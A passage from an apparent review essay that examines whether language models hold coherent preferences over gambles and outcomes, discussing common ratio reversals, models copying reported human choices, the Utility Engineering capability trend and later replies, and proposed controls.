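| Reversal disappears only when expected values are supplied alone | Rule suggested by the prompt |
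| Reversal shrinks under some controls but remains | Mixed: errors plus something stable |
| Reversal survives every control | Undecided between a preference, a task rule and a copied human pattern |

The invented model belongs in the second-to-last row. Fractions changed its choices, and position may have, but neither accounts for the reversal.

### Preferences and rules that could survive

A reversal that remains after errors are removed may reflect a coherent preference about more than money. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that these choices can satisfy independence if an outcome includes what the chooser would have received from the other option. Winning nothing after refusing a sure 3,000 is then a different outcome from winning nothing in pair 2.

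For example, take a risk-neutral chooser who, on winning nothing, also suffers regret equal to k times whatever the other option would have paid. In pair 1, the gamble is worth 3,200 − 0.2 × 3,000k, which is less than 3,000 if k is above one third. In pair 2, if separate draws settle the two lotteries, the expected regret is the same for both:

0.8 × 0.25 × 3,000k = 0.75 × 0.2 × 4,000k = 600k.

The 4,000 lottery therefore keeps its lead of 50, and the chooser shows the common ratio effect.

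A researcher could test this by using one draw for both lotteries in pair 2, so that every ticket that wins 4,000 in one also wins 3,000 in the other. The expected regret is then 150 times k for the 4,000 lottery and zero for the 3,000 lottery. If k is above one third, the chooser now takes the 3,000 option in both pairs. Someone who cares only about each lottery's own payoffs and probabilities would not respond to the change. Without such a prediction, the explanation is too easy to give, because a sufficiently detailed description of the outcomes can make almost any choice look consistent.

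The model may instead have adopted a rule for the task, such as "take a sure gain if there is one, otherwise take the higher expected value". This rule produces the reversal without any errors in reading or arithmetic. A model might apply it only to short questions about gambles, whereas a preference should carry over to other tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design suited to testing this. It combines choices from fifteen kinds of task in one utility function, allows for noisy choices and occasional random ones, and checks whether the utility function agrees with the preferences that models reveal in strategic interactions.

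The third possibility is that the model reproduces a human pattern from its training text. Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries are famous, so a model has probably seen them many times, along with people's answers. One check is to change the amounts and probabilities, but if the reversal then disappears, the new lotteries may only be less suited to producing it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid found that the effect weakens outside the range researchers have traditionally used. Their majority test detected the effect and its reverse equally often, 10% of the time each, in data from McGranaghan and colleagues that covered other combinations.

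A better check is to change a famous problem so that a copied answer no longer fits. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected value is infinite, but people offer only modest sums to play. A model could give a modest figure because it has evaluated the risk or because it is repeating the usual answer. One could, for instance, cap the game at five or fifty tosses and see whether the model's bids change sensibly.

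### Models that follow reported human choices

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested copying directly by telling models what people had chosen. The study ran 100 separate sessions in each condition for both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B.

The first study described two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one but which people "tend to treat differently". In one condition, the prompt said that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. The other condition swapped the currencies. The two models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a sure 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. The lottery always pays 10 units, so favouring people's preferred currency costs nothing when the sure amount is 10 and half the money when it is 5. Across both models, 37.5% of sessions followed people's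 preference when doing so cost nothing, and 17.0% did when it cost half the money.

This behaviour could be sensible, since people may have had some unstated reason to like Tenits. The second study removed that justification. Its prompt stated that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. These choices gave no evidence of which currency people preferred, because someone who liked both equally, or who had a very slight preference for Tanas, would make the same ones. Yet the models favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before. In every session, GPT-4o's written response included the inference that people preferred the currency they had chosen. The prompt's statement that people treat the currencies differently may have encouraged this inference.

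The third study concerned loss aversion. Its gambles offered an even chance of winning $6 or losing an amount from $2 to $7, and the prompt included the responses of people in a fictitious experiment. Most of these people rejected gambles with a possible loss of $4 or more in one version, and accepted gambles with possible losses of up to $6 in the other. The experiment had 10,583 participants in half the prompts and 43 in the rest.

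Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated loss aversion by dividing the $6 gain by the smallest loss the model rejected and by the largest loss it accepted, then averaging the two ratios. A model that accepts a loss of $4 but rejects $5 gets (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35.

| Reported human behaviour | GPT-4o, large / small sample | Qwen, large / small sample |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1.257 / 1.218 | 1.742 / 1.742 |
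| Gain seeking | 1.072 / 1.072 | 0.940 / 0.929 |

Someone who accepts a $3 loss but rejects a $4 loss scores 1.75, and someone who accepts a $6 loss but rejects a $7 loss scores 0.929. Qwen came close to copying the majority's answers exactly, while GPT-4o moved much less. The reported sample size made almost no difference. In the first two studies, copying weakened as it meant giving up more expected value. Here, GPT-4o copied more when the possible loss was $5, where rejecting the gamble gives up a little expected value, than when it was $6, where rejecting it gives up none.

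In the last study, the models read the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion, which explicitly described it as a bias. The reviews had estimated people's loss aversion at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's estimated loss aversion was 1.09 when it read nothing, 1.79 after the first abstract and 1.04 after the third. Qwen's was 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the third. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its estimates were 1.52 after the first and 1.08 after the third. The study did not test Qwen on the full papers because they were too long for it to handle well.

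Numeracy errors can't explain these differences. The gambles were identical whichever review the model had read, and comparing a $6 gain with a $4 loss is easy. A comprehension check would probably have found nothing wrong. But the results aren't clear evidence of a stable preference either, because a preference about gambles should not depend on which review the model has just read.

The last study is weaker evidence of spontaneous copying than the first three. Its prompt told the models to answer "using \*only\* the information provided below", which could reasonably mean responding as the people in the review did. In a follow-up where GPT-4o answered for all the gambles at once, the reported behaviour affected its answers only when the gain and the loss were equal.

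Yechiam and Tarabeih see their results as a clue to how biases arise from training text, but a paper in the prompt may have much more influence than the same paper among billions of training documents. GPT-4o's score of 1.09 without a paper suggests this, since the model had presumably encountered many descriptions of loss aversion in training, yet showed almost none until the prompt supplied one. Yechiam and Tarabeih call the 1.09 a very minor bias, but a model that maximizes expected value and declines ties would score 1.10, because it would accept a $5 loss and reject a $6 one.

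Other evidence fits copying better. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve older models classic psychology questions. On questions about preferences, the more advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers that violated expected utility. Claude 3 Opus did so on four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three and the older Claude 2 on one. But on questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, the more advanced or larger models gave less human-like answers and were correct more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

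If poor reasoning had caused the violations, they should have become rarer as the models' answers about beliefs improved. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made the larger models' preferences more human-like, but better recall of famous problems would have the same effect. Six questions is a small sample, and reasoning models' choices have since moved closer to expected value.

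### Coherence and capability in *Utility Engineering*

The best-known claim about capability and coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and required a one-letter answer. They then treated each outcome's utility as normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

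Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

with Φ defined as before. If this formula predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, a single ranking describes the model's answers well.

In the later version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, the accuracy of these predictions correlated at 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for simulated random answers. In the most capable models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

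Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as capability rose (correlation −0.874). It also shrank when the prompt named an uncertain event, such as an election, and left the model to judge the probabilities. They conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

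The same trends would appear if every model had the same preferences and only its mistakes became rarer. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes consistently but gives the wrong answer to each comparison with probability e. Its answers form a cycle with probability

(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If the error rate fell from 20% to 2%, cycles would fall from 16% to about 2% without any change in preferences. The lottery result has a similar explanation. If a prize has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, an 80% chance of the prize should have a utility of 0.8. A weak model that treats every lottery as a coin toss would value this one at 0.5, while a better model that misreads 80% as 78% would value it at 0.78.

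Two other findings fit both explanations. More capable models had more similar utilities, but noise makes utilities look less similar than they are. If two models had identical utilities and half the variation in each set of estimates were noise, the estimates would have a correlation of only 0.5. The researchers could also predict a large Llama model's utilities from its internal activity much better than they could a small one's. The small model may have had no ranking to find, or its estimated ranking may have been mostly noise.

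The effect of option order is just as ambiguous. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered A, whichever option that was, but when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option in either order. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging the two orders did improve their predictions. But averaging would also help if the model simply picked by position when a choice was close. They found very similar rankings across different languages, labels and wordings, but ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the results reveal little about how errors change with capability.

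### Replies and a control for the trend

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the link with scale. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They then had models compare all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

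| Model | Better version chosen in direct comparisons | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 96–99% | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98–99% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The direct comparisons work like a dominance test. The models almost always chose the better version when the two were compared directly, but their choices were often inconsistent with that ranking when the versions were compared with another option. The largest model was not the most consistent, but three sizes from one family can't establish whether size affects consistency, especially as developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

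The pass rate is a flawed measure of coherence because a model that ignored the improvements and always rejected the outcome would pass every time. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices barely responded to the improvements, had the highest score (80.1% with reasoning). Reasoning made a significant upward trend less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, which suggests that some of their gains came from responding less to the improvements.

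Turning reasoning on is still informative because it changes how well a model works through a question without retraining it. Tak and colleagues likewise found that models followed the four axioms of expected utility more closely when they reasoned. A new set of values seems unlikely to form within one answer, so these gains probably come from fewer errors, or from a rule adopted while reasoning, rather than from newly formed preferences.

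Other researchers have replied by questioning how much a coherent ranking reveals. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should need $10 to accept the second in place of the first. The models' answers departed too far from such relations for one utility function to summarize them faithfully. The models were judging other people's preferences, but the result also matters for lotteries, because expected utility depends on how much outcomes differ in utility as well as how they rank.

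In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) reproduced the coherent rankings in seven newer models, with an average prediction accuracy of 94.4%. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. In a separate comparison with the funded outcome held fixed, judges preferred work written after a direct appeal for effort to work written without one 76.8% of the time, so the models could produce better work. A ranking can therefore be a preference, in the sense of a stable pattern of choices, without motivating anything else the model does.

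Researchers could separate the two explanations of the capability trend by asking every model comprehension questions about the same lotteries it ranks, then comparing models only on lotteries that they all read and calculate almost perfectly. If weak models then agreed with expected utility as closely as strong ones, the original trend would probably have come from errors disappearing. If a gap remained, it would be more plausible that preferences form with capability, although the gap might also exist because weak models fail to use what they have read.

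A second control would be to train a small and a large model to have the same known utility function, as Buchanan and Foster did with one model, and then give both the *Utility Engineering* test. The small model might reproduce the trained utilities for single outcomes but still score much worse than the large one on new lotteries. If so, a low score in an ordinary small model would be poor evidence that it lacked preferences.
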